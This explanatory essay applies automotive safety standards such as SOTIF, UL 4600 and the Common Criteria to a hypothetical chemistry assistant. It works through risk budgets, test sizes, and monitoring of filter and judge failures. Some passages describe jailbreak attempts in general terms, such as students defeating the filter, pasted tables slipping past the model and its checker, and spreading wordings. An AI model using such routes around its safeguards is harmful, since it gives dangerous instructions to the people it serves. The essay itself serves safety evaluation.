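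This division suits cars because nearly every driver wants the car to detect pedestrians. SOTIF's methods also apply reasonably well to a student who asks the assistant about a poison out of curiosity, since he is comparable to the inattentive driver. They don't cover a student who spends an evening trying to defeat the filter, although the content restriction is partly meant for students like him.

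Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, evaluators score an attack by the time, expertise and equipment it needs, how much the attacker must know about the product, and how much access to it he must have. The total gives a grade of attack potential, and a certificate claims resistance up to a stated grade. These factors correspond closely to the knowledge, access and budget of an adversary model. For smart cards, evaluators also score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. This distinction is very important for language models, since repeating an attack may only take copying and pasting.

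The grades contain no violation rate, and they depend on the evaluators' judgement. The assistant's developer could still use them to define the class A, for instance by requiring resistance to attackers of basic potential, and then test the claim with people who match that grade. AI companies have begun to look for their own common scale. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released the first version of a framework for rating the severity of attempts to bypass a model's cybersecurity safeguards.

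### Does a probability over attackers mean anything?

Many security engineers distrust any estimate of the probability of attack. Unlike rain, which falls regardless of what a car's camera handles badly, attackers study the defence and pick its weakest point. They may also wait until someone else has found a way in. If the developer fixes one weakness, attackers move to another, so last year's frequency describes attacks on a different system. On this view, a percentage gives false precision to a guess about human intentions, and the only useful statement is how much effort an attack takes.

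The usual answer is that deliberate acts can still have stable frequencies. Burglars choose which houses to rob, but insurers can still price burglary because the number of burglaries in a city changes slowly from year to year. A developer also needs at least a rough estimate of how often attackers will succeed to decide how much to spend on filters.

The insurance comparison is weaker for language models. A burglar with a new technique still has to visit each house, but a published attack prompt can raise every attacker's success rate the same day. The annual frequency of successful attacks on the assistant could therefore change tenfold without warning, so a developer has little basis for bounding it.

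The claim about 59 testers is different because it concerns the share of a defined group who would succeed under stated conditions with the methods they knew at the time, not who will attack or when. That share is an ordinary frequency, and another team could repeat the test. Dropping the conditions and presenting "fewer than 5% of these students within eight hours" as a 5% chance that the instructions will get out misstates the claim.

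Sharma and colleagues make several extra assumptions to connect their results to real harm. They model a weapons process as a series of steps and give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one, based on their best tester's results. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative and acknowledge that it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. In their data, some questions were much easier than others, so an attacker would get all the answers far more often for a process made up of the easier ones. An attacker who gets nine answers can also look for the tenth in a textbook, or ask another company's AI model that costs less than $300 to jailbreak.

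## Where the permitted rate comes from: SOTIF and the risk budget

The chemistry assistant's developer can test whether the violation rate is at most 1 in 1,000, but hasn't yet justified choosing that bound over 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Car makers have the same problem when they set a permitted error rate for a camera. They start from the amount of harm that people accept on the roads and work back to the error rate that keeps the car within that amount. The main standard for this work is ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality".

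### Harm from a car that works as built

ISO 26262, the older standard for malfunctions, assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as specified. ISO 21448 covers the cases where that assumption is wrong, either because the specification has a gap, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included, or because the technology has a limit, such as a sensor's short range. ISO accepts that both could be called design faults, but treats them separately from faults such as software bugs because they need different measures. A camera system will always misread some scenes, even if programmers remove every bug in its software.

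*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives potholes as an example. Under ISO 26262, engineers analyse bad road surfaces only if the description of the car's function requires the car to adapt to them, for instance by slowing down. If the description leaves potholes out, a car that hits one at full speed hasn't malfunctioned.

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. The mildest combinations are rated QM, for quality management, which carries no special safety requirements. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026) warn that some engineers wrongly take QM to mean that a component can't cause harm. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a function that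 lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. It was rated QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. But if the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel just when the car needs steering.

### From a hazard to a validation target

One of ISO's examples shows how its main terms connect. An emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes hard on a motorway. The hazard is the needless braking, because the car behind may hit the braking car. The triggering condition is what made the software misread the sign, such as the sign's position on a bend. The acceptance criterion is the tolerable level of this risk, such as one accident per so many kilometres. The validation target is the test result that engineers will accept as evidence that the car meets the criterion, such as a long test drive without needless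 braking.

The acceptance criterion limits harm, while the validation target concerns behaviour in a test. To derive the target from the criterion, engineers have to estimate how often the behaviour leads to harm and choose a confidence level. For the chemistry assistant, the criterion would be a limit on the number of people harmed. Engineers would use the harm estimate to convert that limit into a bound on violations, here 1 in 1,000 conversations. They would then use the confidence level to convert the bound into a target, which could be 2,995 test conversations without a violation.

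ISO doesn't set the criterion itself. It defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which gives an engineer no number. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that can supply one:

- *Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB, "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.
- A positive risk balance requires an automated car to cause less harm than human drivers do.
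- ALARP requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which depends on what further reductions would cost.
- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) compares the added risk of death with the lowest natural death rate in the population.

These principles can conflict. Werling and colleagues calculate that MEM would permit about 25 deaths per billion hours for a car in use 400 hours a year. In their invented example statistics, human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion hours. A car that caused 15 would meet the MEM limit but be worse than a human driver.

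### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO also sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known to engineers and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can reproduce a known hazardous scenario on a test track, but they can find an unknown one only by exposing the car to varied conditions. ISO (2019) therefore links verification mainly to known scenarios and validation mainly to unknown ones.

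In an annex to the same edition, ISO (2019) applies this to a radar-based emergency braking system. Manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans can all produce echoes that the software takes for an obstacle. The engineers first limit how hard or how long the car may brake, so that a false alarm does less damage. They then test the known causes one by one and eliminate all of them except a moving drinks can. They accept this cause because a can seldom rolls in front of a car. Finally, they look for unknown causes with an endurance run in conditions typical of the market where they will sell the car.

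For the chemistry assistant, a pasted spreadsheet that gets it to give the instructions is an unknown hazardous scenario until it turns up in a random sample of conversations. After that, the scenario is known and the developer can test it directly. But the developer has less reason than the car maker to leave a known weakness in place because it is rare. The weakness may not stay rare, since a wording that works can spread through a school in a day, whereas drinks cans don't roll into the road more often once engineers know about them.

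### How often may a car brake for nothing?

A second annex contains a full derivation of a permitted error rate, again for emergency braking. The software brakes when an object is probably there, a collision with it is probable, and little time is left. A false alarm counts as hazardous if the car brakes for longer than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need to.

Most false alarms do no harm, so the engineers first estimate what share of them would cause a crash. They simulate one car following another at the same speed and make the front car brake for no reason. Each run draws the distance between the cars and the rear driver's reaction time from known distributions. The share of runs that end in a collision is P, which depends on speed.

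Next, the engineers use traffic statistics to find how far people now drive between rear-end collisions. If N cars each travel K kilometres a year and have A such collisions between them, the average distance is N · K / A. The required distance between false alarms is then

D = P · C · N · K / A

where C is a safety factor. ISO does this calculation separately for each range of speed limits.

The US average gives an idea of the scale. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes in 2019. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, or about 1.5 million miles per crash. If 1 in 20 false alarms led to a crash (an invented figure) and the safety factor were 1, the car would be allowed one false alarm per 75,000 miles.

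That allowance is generous because, at exactly this rate, false alarms alone would cause one rear-end crash per 1.5 million miles, as many as now happen from all causes combined. The total would rise unless the system prevented at least as many crashes. ISO aims to keep the user's risk from rising, so either the crashes prevented or the safety factor must offset the added crashes.

By the zero-failure rule, driving 75,000 miles without a false alarm supports this rate with only 63% confidence, and reaching 95% would take about 225,000 miles. ISO suggests that no further allowance for confidence may be needed if the crash simulation uses cautious assumptions. This saves a lot of driving, but readers can't tell how much confidence the cautious assumptions add. The chemistry assistant's developer would do better to state the confidence level and any safety factor separately.

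### BMW's risk budget

Emergency braking assists a driver who is still watching the road. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. Werling and colleagues, some of whom work at BMW, describe the safety framework behind it. They chose the figures in their examples to explain the method, so readers can infer little about the real car from them.

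The calculation starts from a human baseline. In the example, a billion hours of manual driving in such traffic lead to 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries an hour. The automated car's rate has to be lower than this by a chosen safety factor, counting only crashes it causes. The car also has to beat human drivers separately on deaths and on injuries of any severity, so that a drop in minor injuries can't offset a rise in deaths.

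Showing a rate no higher than the baseline by driving alone would take about 20 million hours without a severe injury, at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 23 years. Werling and colleagues call this the "Approval Trap". Their way out is to treat the permitted injury rate as a budget, give each hazardous scenario a share, and calculate what that share permits:

injuries per hour = λ · p_b · p_c · p_i

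Here λ is how often the scenario occurs per hour, p_b is the probability that the car behaves hazardously in it, p_c is the probability that this leads to a collision, and p_i is the probability that the collision causes an injury of the stated severity. For a continuous task, such as following a truck, the share of driving time spent on the task replaces λ, and an hourly failure rate replaces p_b.

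They first set p_b to 1, as if the car did nothing to avoid the danger.

| | A tree falls just in front of the car | A vehicle has stopped between two lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios per hour (λ) | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.02, or one every 50 hours |
| Probability of a collision (p_c) | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of injury (p_i) | 0.1 (severe or fatal) | 0.1 (fatal) |
| Injuries per hour if the car does nothing | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.002 |

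The tree uses only 0.4% of the budget for severe and fatal injuries, so Werling and colleagues accept the risk and require nothing. The stopped vehicle would cause one death every 500 hours, so the car has to react to it. They give this scenario a budget of one death per billion hours, a tenth of the human baseline for deaths, and solve for p_b:

p_b = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The car may therefore fail in 1 of every 2 million such encounters. If this rate had been unattainable, they could have changed the product. In another example, they advise leaving out automatic lane changes because the sensors could hardly meet the required rate. Similarly, the chemistry assistant's developer could stop accepting uploaded documents if it can't make the assistant's answers to them safe enough.

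Splitting the budget doesn't make testing easier unless the car is built from parts that are unlikely to fail together. A car meets a vehicle stopped between lanes once every 50 hours, so 2 million encounters would take 100 million hours of driving, five times as long as the test of the whole car.

### Three sensors and a vote

BMW's example car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each looks for the obstacle separately, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect a danger. A single sensor therefore can't prevent braking by missing the obstacle or cause it by raising a false alarm.

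Suppose that in 1,000 test encounters the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's miss probability with a Bayesian formula, (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same obstacle is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 91,000. To get the same estimate by testing the finished car as a whole, BMW would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The vote reduces the testing by a factor of about 100.

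This figure is a best estimate with no safety margin. Using the 95% upper bound for each sensor in the formula gives about 6 in 100,000, nearly six times as high. Even the best estimate is too high for the stopped vehicle, where the budget permits only 0.05 in 100,000. By the Bayesian formula, the estimate would fall to that rate if all three sensors got through about 2,450 encounters without a miss. That would take a long series of track tests, but it is far more feasible than 2 million encounters.

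A sensor can also detect the obstacle too late. Werling and colleagues simulated 100,000 encounters, drawing the car's speed, the obstacle's position and each sensor's detection distance at random. They then calculated the speed of any collision. The probability of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 in 100,000 encounters. Since two sensors miss the obstacle entirely in only about 1 in 100,000 encounters, most of these injuries must have come from late detection.

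At one encounter every 50 hours, this amounts to about 1.1 injuries per million hours, more than seven times the human baseline for all scenarios combined. The simulation linked most of the risk to high speed, which shortened the detection distance and lengthened the braking distance. Werling and colleagues rejected a lower top speed because drivers would be unable to use the function too often. They also kept the sensors' slight delay because it filters out false alarms. Instead, they limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, because vehicles tended to stop between lanes when that traffic was congested.

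### When the sensors fail together

The figure of 1 in 91,000 holds only if the sensors miss obstacles independently. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar can both struggle to tell a stationary object from its background, so when one misses an obstacle, the other is more likely to miss it too.

Engineers often describe this with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a cause common to all the components. In the table, only the beta factor changes, and each sensor's miss probability stays fixed.

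| Share of misses common to all three sensors | Probability that the car misses the obstacle | Compared with independent sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 91,000 | |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | 2.8 times as high |
| 5% | 1 in 9,100 | 10 times as high |
| 10% | 1 in 4,800 | 19 times as high |

If only 5% of misses have a common cause, the car loses nine tenths of the benefit the vote seemed to provide. The 1,000 encounters can't rule this out. Even if no two sensors missed the same obstacle, engineers could conclude from the zero-failure rule only that joint misses happen in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 encounters, which is about 270 times the calculated figure. Most of the hundredfold reduction in tests therefore comes from an assumption about the design, which engineers have to support with other evidence.

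Werling and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the parts fail independently. The sensors work on different physical principles, and BMW trains the software for each on separate data. Engineers estimate miss rates separately for each scenario, so that stationary and moving obstacles aren't averaged together. They also run planned experiments to find conditions that affect several parts at once, such as rain, which shortens the detection distance and makes the road slippery. But Werling and colleagues admit that the strength of this dependence is hard to estimate when failures are rare. ISO also tells engineers to account for any dependence if they use the parts' independence to justify less testing.

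The chemistry assistant has a similar arrangement if a filter checks the model's answers. Suppose the model alone would break the rule in 1 of 50 conversations that seek the instructions, and the filter misses 1 in 20 of the violations in a standard test set. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 1,000, which equals the bound. But filters are often built from language models too, and may fail on the same unusual inputs as the model they check, such as pasted tables. If the filter misses half of this model's violations, the rate is 1 in 100, ten times the bound. The developer therefore has to measure the filter on the model's own violations, or test the two together.

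### The step from the car to the component

Werling and colleagues say that existing standards give little help with this calculation. For cars that drive without constant supervision, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's acceptance criterion into performance figures for components, but "stays vague on how to accomplish that". It only mentions the simulations and sensitivity analyses that BMW's method depends on. Werling and colleagues also say that ISO/PAS 8800, a newer guide to AI in road vehicles, assumes someone has already assigned an error rate to the AI component.

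The braking example from 2019 partly answers this criticism because it derives a false alarm rate from crash statistics. But that rate applies to the whole braking function, in a car with an attentive driver, and the supplier of the radar software can't work out from it how many errors the software may make. Abbaspour and colleagues are less critical of the standards. In their account, developers divide the overall criteria into targets for each class of scenario and use a tree diagram to trace each hazard to its causes. But in their example of hands-off driving, they assume that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion instead of calculating the risk, so the example doesn't show how to get a number for the perception software.

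One argument for leaving the method open is that ISO 21448 applies to everything from lane-keeping aids to driverless taxis, and a calculation that suits a system that takes a vote among three sensors may not suit a car with a single neural network. However, two manufacturers can then follow the same standard and arrive at very different error rates for the same component.

BMW's calculation also covers only performance limitations. Werling and colleagues leave programming errors to ISO 26262's development rules because engineers have no widely accepted way to measure software reliability statistically.

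### A harm budget for the chemistry assistant

The risk equation transfers to the assistant with different factors. The scenario is a conversation that seeks the instructions, the hazardous behaviour is a violation, and a single probability h, that a violation leads to someone being hurt, replaces the probabilities of collision and injury:

harms per month = 20,000 · r · h

Suppose that 1 violation in 10,000 leads to harm, and that the developer accepts 0.002 harms a month, or one in about 42 years. Then

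r = 0.002 / (20,000 × 0.0001) = 0.001

which is the bound of 1 in 1,000.

This budget is a monthly total, whereas BMW's is a rate per hour. An hourly rate makes sense for cars because each automated hour replaces an hour of human driving, which also causes injuries. The assistant replaces nothing comparable, so there is less reason to let the total harm grow with the number of users. If users seek the instructions in twice as many conversations, the bound has to tighten to 1 in 2,000 to stay within the monthly budget.

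The developer could also set a separate limit for each level of injury, as BMW does. A substance that could poison one person would then have a different risk budget, and so a different permitted violation rate, from one that could poison a crowd.

### The inputs that nobody can measure

Given a definition of seeking, the developer can estimate how many conversations seek the instructions, and it can measure the violation rate with the methods described earlier. But it has no data for h, and the bound changes in proportion to h.

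| Share of violations that lead to harm (h) | Permitted violation rate | Violations a month | Clean conversations needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 200 | 299 |

Car makers can use crash tests and accident records to estimate the chance of injury. To estimate h, the developer would have to follow up every user who received the instructions. At 20 violations a month, it would take about 125 years without a single harm to show with 95% confidence that h is at most 1 in 10,000. If a user did cause harm, someone would also have to decide whether that user could have found the same instructions in a library.

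The multiplication also leaves out a dependence like the one between the sensors. Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 users who seek the instructions mean to hurt someone, and that 1 in 100 of these would succeed with them. If violations are spread randomly among the 20,000 users, h is 1 in 10,000 and the assistant stays within its budget. But people who mean harm probably try harder than curious students. If they received 10 of the month's 20 violations, the expected harm would be 0.1 a month, 50 times the budget, even though the violation rate is the same. The right value of h is therefore an average over the people who get the instructions, who may be quite unlike the people who ask for them.

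Someone has to choose the budget of 0.002 harms a month, rather than measure it. BMW could take its limit from accident statistics for human drivers, but homework assistants have no equivalent, and "no worse than a web search" only helps if someone knows how much harm web searches cause. A developer that profits from a lenient bound is poorly placed to choose the figure alone.

An explicit calculation is still better than an unexplained bound of 1 in 1,000, because an outside toxicologist who thinks h is too low can work out how a higher value would change the bound. If she argues that h should be 1 in 1,000 and the developer accepts this, the bound becomes 1 in 10,000 and the test has to be ten times as long.

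## UL 4600: keeping the claim under test after release

A bound that the chemistry assistant met in its acceptance test can stop holding after release, for example if students start asking different questions. Some weaknesses are also too rare for a test of practical size to find. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 separate weaknesses, and students trigger each one once in 100 million conversations. Together they cause 1 violation in 100,000 conversations, the most the bound allows. A test of 299,572 conversations would find about three of them, and fixing those three would lower the violation rate by only 0.3%.

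*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the same problem in self-driving cars. It points out that ISO 21448 allows for improvements after release but assumes the car is already free of unreasonable risk when it is released. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, accepts that a manufacturer may still be quite unsure of this at release, so it requires the manufacturer to keep measuring whether its safety claims hold on the road.

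### A standard without a pass mark

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University is the primary author of UL 4600, as he told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023). Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards body, published the first edition in 2020. The committee that approved it included car developers, suppliers, consumer advocates, academics and government officials, according to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021). The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It added self-driving trucks, as the publisher announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

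UL 4600 requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a design. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its broad top claim rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest on evidence such as tests and simulations. In an example from Koopman (2021), the claim that a car avoids pedestrians rests on three others: it detects them, it steers around those it detects, and it stops if it can't steer around them.

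Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the standard's numbered clauses contain prompts, which are points for the safety case to address. The prompts range from mandatory to recommended, and some warn of common pitfalls. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate. "Safe" means that the remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it, so the manufacturer sets its own limit and then argues that the car meets it. An independent assessor checks that the argument is complete and traceable, but the assessor may be an employee of the manufacturer, and the manufacturer doesn't have to publish the argument.

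This freedom lets the standard apply to designs that nobody had thought of in 2020. It also means two cars can conform even if their makers accept quite different levels of risk, so a buyer would have to read the safety cases to compare them.

### What makes a measurement a safety performance indicator

UL 4600 requires every safety case to include safety performance indicators (SPIs). The standard originally defined these as performance metrics related to safety, which was so broad that people applied the term to almost any measurement. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) proposed narrowing the definition to a metric, backed by evidence, that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". Ratiu and colleagues quote the same definition from the standard's 2023 edition.

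In the definition, "evidence" means that the value is measured rather than calculated from theory. Comparing the value with the threshold gives a yes-or-no result, and a "no" refutes the claim. How smoothly a car takes a bend is an ordinary performance metric, because it matters for comfort and may have nothing to do with crashes. A count of the assistant's violations is also only a metric until the developer sets a threshold and names the claim that depends on it.

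An indicator value on the wrong side of its threshold counts against the claim, but Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false even when all its indicators are within their thresholds.

### From a camera's misses to a refuted claim

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites a clause from the draft of UL 4600 on whether a car perceives its surroundings well enough. The clause requires the manufacturer to report at least how often the system misses objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. But these rates mean little without a threshold. Koopman and Kane imagine an engineer asking whether a camera that misses 1% of objects is good enough, and they answer that it depends on the rest of the car.

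Suppose the safety case claims that the car fails to detect at most 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians in its path. If the car's radar misses 1% of the pedestrians that its camera misses, the camera may miss up to 1% of all pedestrians in the path, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. This 1% is the threshold for the narrower claim about the camera. If the radar instead missed 5% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the camera's threshold would be 0.2%.

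After release, engineers review 50,000 encounters with pedestrians and find that the camera missed 600 of them, or 1.2%. A camera with a 1% miss rate would miss about 500, and would miss 600 or more in fewer than 1 in 100,000 such reviews. The engineers can therefore reject the claim about the camera. The claim about the whole car may still be true, since the radar could be better than they assumed, but the safety case no longer supports it. The engineers have to improve the camera, produce better evidence about the radar, or restrict where the car drives.

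In this review, the engineers can identify a pedestrian the camera missed only if the radar or a later video frame detected that person. If no sensor ever detected the pedestrian, the encounter won't be among the 50,000 unless the car hits the person or someone complains.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts losses or incidents that have happened, such as collisions. A leading indicator measures something that tends to change before losses occur, such as pedestrians missed by a single sensor or unexpected activations of a backup system. UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone, because a manufacturer would learn of a problem only after people had been hurt. It also highly recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators with later losses, so that engineers can correct those that predict badly.

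One incident doesn't always refute a claim. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single car's incident may be the one the budget allows, so engineers have to look at the whole fleet. If the fleet's true incident rate exactly matches the budget, it still has an 8% chance of three or more incidents in 100 million kilometres and a 2% chance of four or more.

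For the chemistry assistant, a poisoning would be a lagging indicator. A violation comes before any poisoning, so the number of violations is a leading indicator of harm. But it is a lagging indicator for the claim about the violation rate, because each violation has already used up part of the allowance. For an earlier warning, the developer has to measure the assumptions behind that claim.

### Thirty-five violations in a month

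The safety case for the assistant claims that at most 1 in 100,000 conversations contains a violation. At exactly that rate, 2 million conversations a month would produce an average of 20 violations. A threshold of 20 would be a poor choice, because the count would exceed it by chance alone in about 44% of months.

If violations are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of k events when the average is 20:

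P(k) = e⁻²⁰ · 20ᵏ / k!

The probability of a count of n or more, if the rate is still at the bound, is the sum of P(k) for all k ≥ n.

| Confirmed violations in a month | Chance of at least this many at the bound | Chance that this happens at least once in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 44% | over 99% |
| 29 | 3.4% | 34% |
| 34 | 0.27% | 3.2% |
| 35 | 0.15% | 1.8% |

A threshold of 29 violations seems strict for one month but would raise a false alarm in about one year out of three. Suppose the developer therefore sets the threshold at 34 before release, and chemists confirm 35 violations in the fourth month. If the claim were true, the probability of 35 or more violations in a month would be at most about 0.0015. This is not the probability that the claim is true, which would require a prior. The developer should withdraw the claim. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at least 1.3 in 100,000.

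Judge errors can't justify keeping the claim, because chemists have confirmed all 35 violations and any the judge missed would raise the count. A better objection is that violations may not be independent. If they came in bursts of five, because students pass on wordings that work, the chance of 35 or more would be about 11% instead of 0.15%. The developer should check for this, but withdraw the claim in the meantime. A wording spreading through a school is an urgent problem even if the long-run average is acceptable.

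The developer can withdraw the claim without switching the assistant off. Ratiu and colleagues sort the possible responses into changes to the safety case, to operations and to the system. For cars, operational changes range from lowering the speed to grounding the whole fleet. The assistant's developer could stop accepting uploaded documents, tighten the filter and tell the schools that the old figure no longer holds. Reinstating the claim for a repaired version would require a new acceptance test.

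A monthly count is slow to reveal a moderate rise. If the true average rose to 40 violations a month, the count would reach the alarm threshold of 34 in about 85% of months. If it rose only to 30, the count would reach 34 in about 26% of months, and there would be a 17% chance of six months without an alarm. A limit on the running total helps. The total over six months has about a 99% chance of reaching 150 if the average is 30 a month, but only about a 0.5% chance if the average is at the bound.

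### Indicators for the assumptions

The developer can detect many changes sooner by counting events that are more common than violations. The thresholds below are invented. The last row uses the earlier example in which the model breaks the rule in 400 conversations a month and the filter stops all but 20 of these violations.

| Measurement | Assumed value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations that seek the instructions | 1% | 1.2% |
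| Share of those conversations in a language outside the operational design domain | 1% | 2% |
| Share of sampled conversations on which two judges disagree | 1% | 2% |
| Conversations in which the filter blocks a violation | 380 a month | 450 a month |

If the share of conversations that seek the instructions rose to 1.2%, an assistant with exactly 1 violation per 1,000 relevant conversations would produce 24 violations a month, exceeding the overall bound. The count would reach 34 in only about 3% of such months. But the developer could detect the change within a day from the share of relevant conversations, because the assistant would receive about 800 of them instead of 667. The developer would need to allow for ordinary variation, such as more chemistry questions before exams.

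This share also helps explain the 35 violations. If it had risen to 1.75%, there would have been 35,000 relevant conversations, still with 1 violation per 1,000, and the assumption about users would have failed. If the share had stayed at 1%, the rate would be 1.75 per 1,000, and the model or its filter would be the more likely cause.

If more conversations fall outside the domain, more will slip past the language check. Disagreement between judges is a sign that students have begun to write in ways that at least one judge handles badly, so chemists should read the disputed conversations. This works only if the judges differ enough to make different mistakes.

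Filter blocks resemble the backup activations in a car. If the model began to break the rule 50% more often, blocks would rise from 380 to 570 a month, and the increase would be clear within about a week. This early warning fails if students find a wording that gets past both the model and the filter, because violations would then rise without an increase in blocks.

### What monitoring misses

Monitoring misses violations that the judge doesn't flag and users who split the steps between accounts. If the permitted rate is 20 violations a month and sensitivity is 0.2, an assistant with 100 violations a month would have about 20 confirmed, so it would appear to meet the limit at five times the permitted rate.

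Detectors for unfamiliar inputs have a related weakness. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only the differences that mattered in training. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in some other way, the network may represent it as familiar, and the detector will not flag it.

Engineers can also choose indicators that leave out an important kind of harm. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents involving driverless taxis, many of which blocked or delayed emergency crews. Koopman and Widen note that nobody had definitively shown that this interference hurt anyone. Many of the taxis had stopped because their software could not determine what to do, and stopping reduced their own risk of a crash. An indicator based only on crashes would have missed most of these incidents.

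Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If a serious loss occurs and no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold, the set of indicators is incomplete. If an indicator crosses its threshold again before engineers have finished investigating the previous crossing, the team can't keep up and has to restrict the system immediately. These proposals seem sensible, but Ratiu and colleagues call them an initial step and have yet to validate them. The proposed checks also can't give warning of a first loss that no indicator predicted.

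Even perfect monitoring of violations would come too late to prevent some of the harm. A manufacturer can update every car before most of them encounter the same hazard, but the developer of a chemistry assistant can't retract instructions that 35 users have already read.

### One number for risk, or several limits

Under the assistant's overall bound, any 20 violations a month count the same, whatever causes them and whoever they might harm. Car companies often use a similar overall rate, such as injuries per million miles, and argue that a self-driving car is safe enough if its rate is below that of human drivers. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) agree that a new car should meet this condition but argue that it is not enough.

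Their main objection is that a lower total can hide a shift of risk onto one group. They cite a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He says he doesn't expect this to happen, and uses it only to show that the total can't be all that matters.

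A good overall safety record also doesn't excuse a recurring failure that the manufacturer could fix at reasonable cost. American regulators already look for such patterns. They had a carmaker recall vehicles that its engineers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, regardless of those vehicles' overall crash rate. Similarly, a court doesn't acquit a driver who killed someone by running a red light just because the driver had been careful for 40 years.

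Total deaths can fall even when the self-driving software makes the car more dangerous. Suppose automatic emergency braking cuts deaths by 20%, and self-driving software then raises the remaining deaths by 12.5%. Deaths fall by 10% overall (0.8 × 1.125 = 0.9), so the manufacturer can claim that its self-driving car saves lives, although the same car would be safer with a human driver and the braking system. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They also point out that the human baseline varies by road type. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, so the result of the comparison can depend on which roads are chosen.

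The argument for using total deaths is that every death counts equally, and that extra conditions can lead to more deaths. Suppose 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 20 of them pedestrians. Self-driving cars would reduce the other deaths from 80 to 40 but raise pedestrian deaths from 20 to 24. A rule against any increase in pedestrian deaths would keep these cars off the road, and 36 more people would die each year than with the cars. Koopman and Widen cite supporters of early release who argue, for reasons like these, that even a 10% reduction in deaths justifies putting the cars on the road.

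A total is also easier to check than a long list of conditions, if it comes with a reliable measure of exposure. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, who defend careful comparisons of crash rates, complain that public crash reports for automated cars omit the number of miles driven. Waymo benefits from such comparisons, but its researchers are right that nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

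Koopman keeps the total as one of several minimum conditions, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Among other things, a car must also not substantially increase risk for any identifiable group or break traffic rules without justification. It has to meet every condition, however well it does on the rest. Koopman concedes that this may save somewhat fewer lives at first. Much of his argument is a prediction that the public will reject cars that fail these conditions, which doesn't show that the public would be right. His conditions are most convincing when the manufacturer could fix the problem quickly, because waiting then loses few lives, and less convincing when a fix would take years.

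The assistant's developer faces the same choice. All 20 permitted violations could occur in Spanish, which accounts for only 1,600 relevant conversations a month, for a rate of 1 in 80. They could all concern the most dangerous substance on the list, or come from one wording that the developer knew about and never blocked. The assistant also shifts risk, because students benefit from it while the victim of a poisoning may never have used it.

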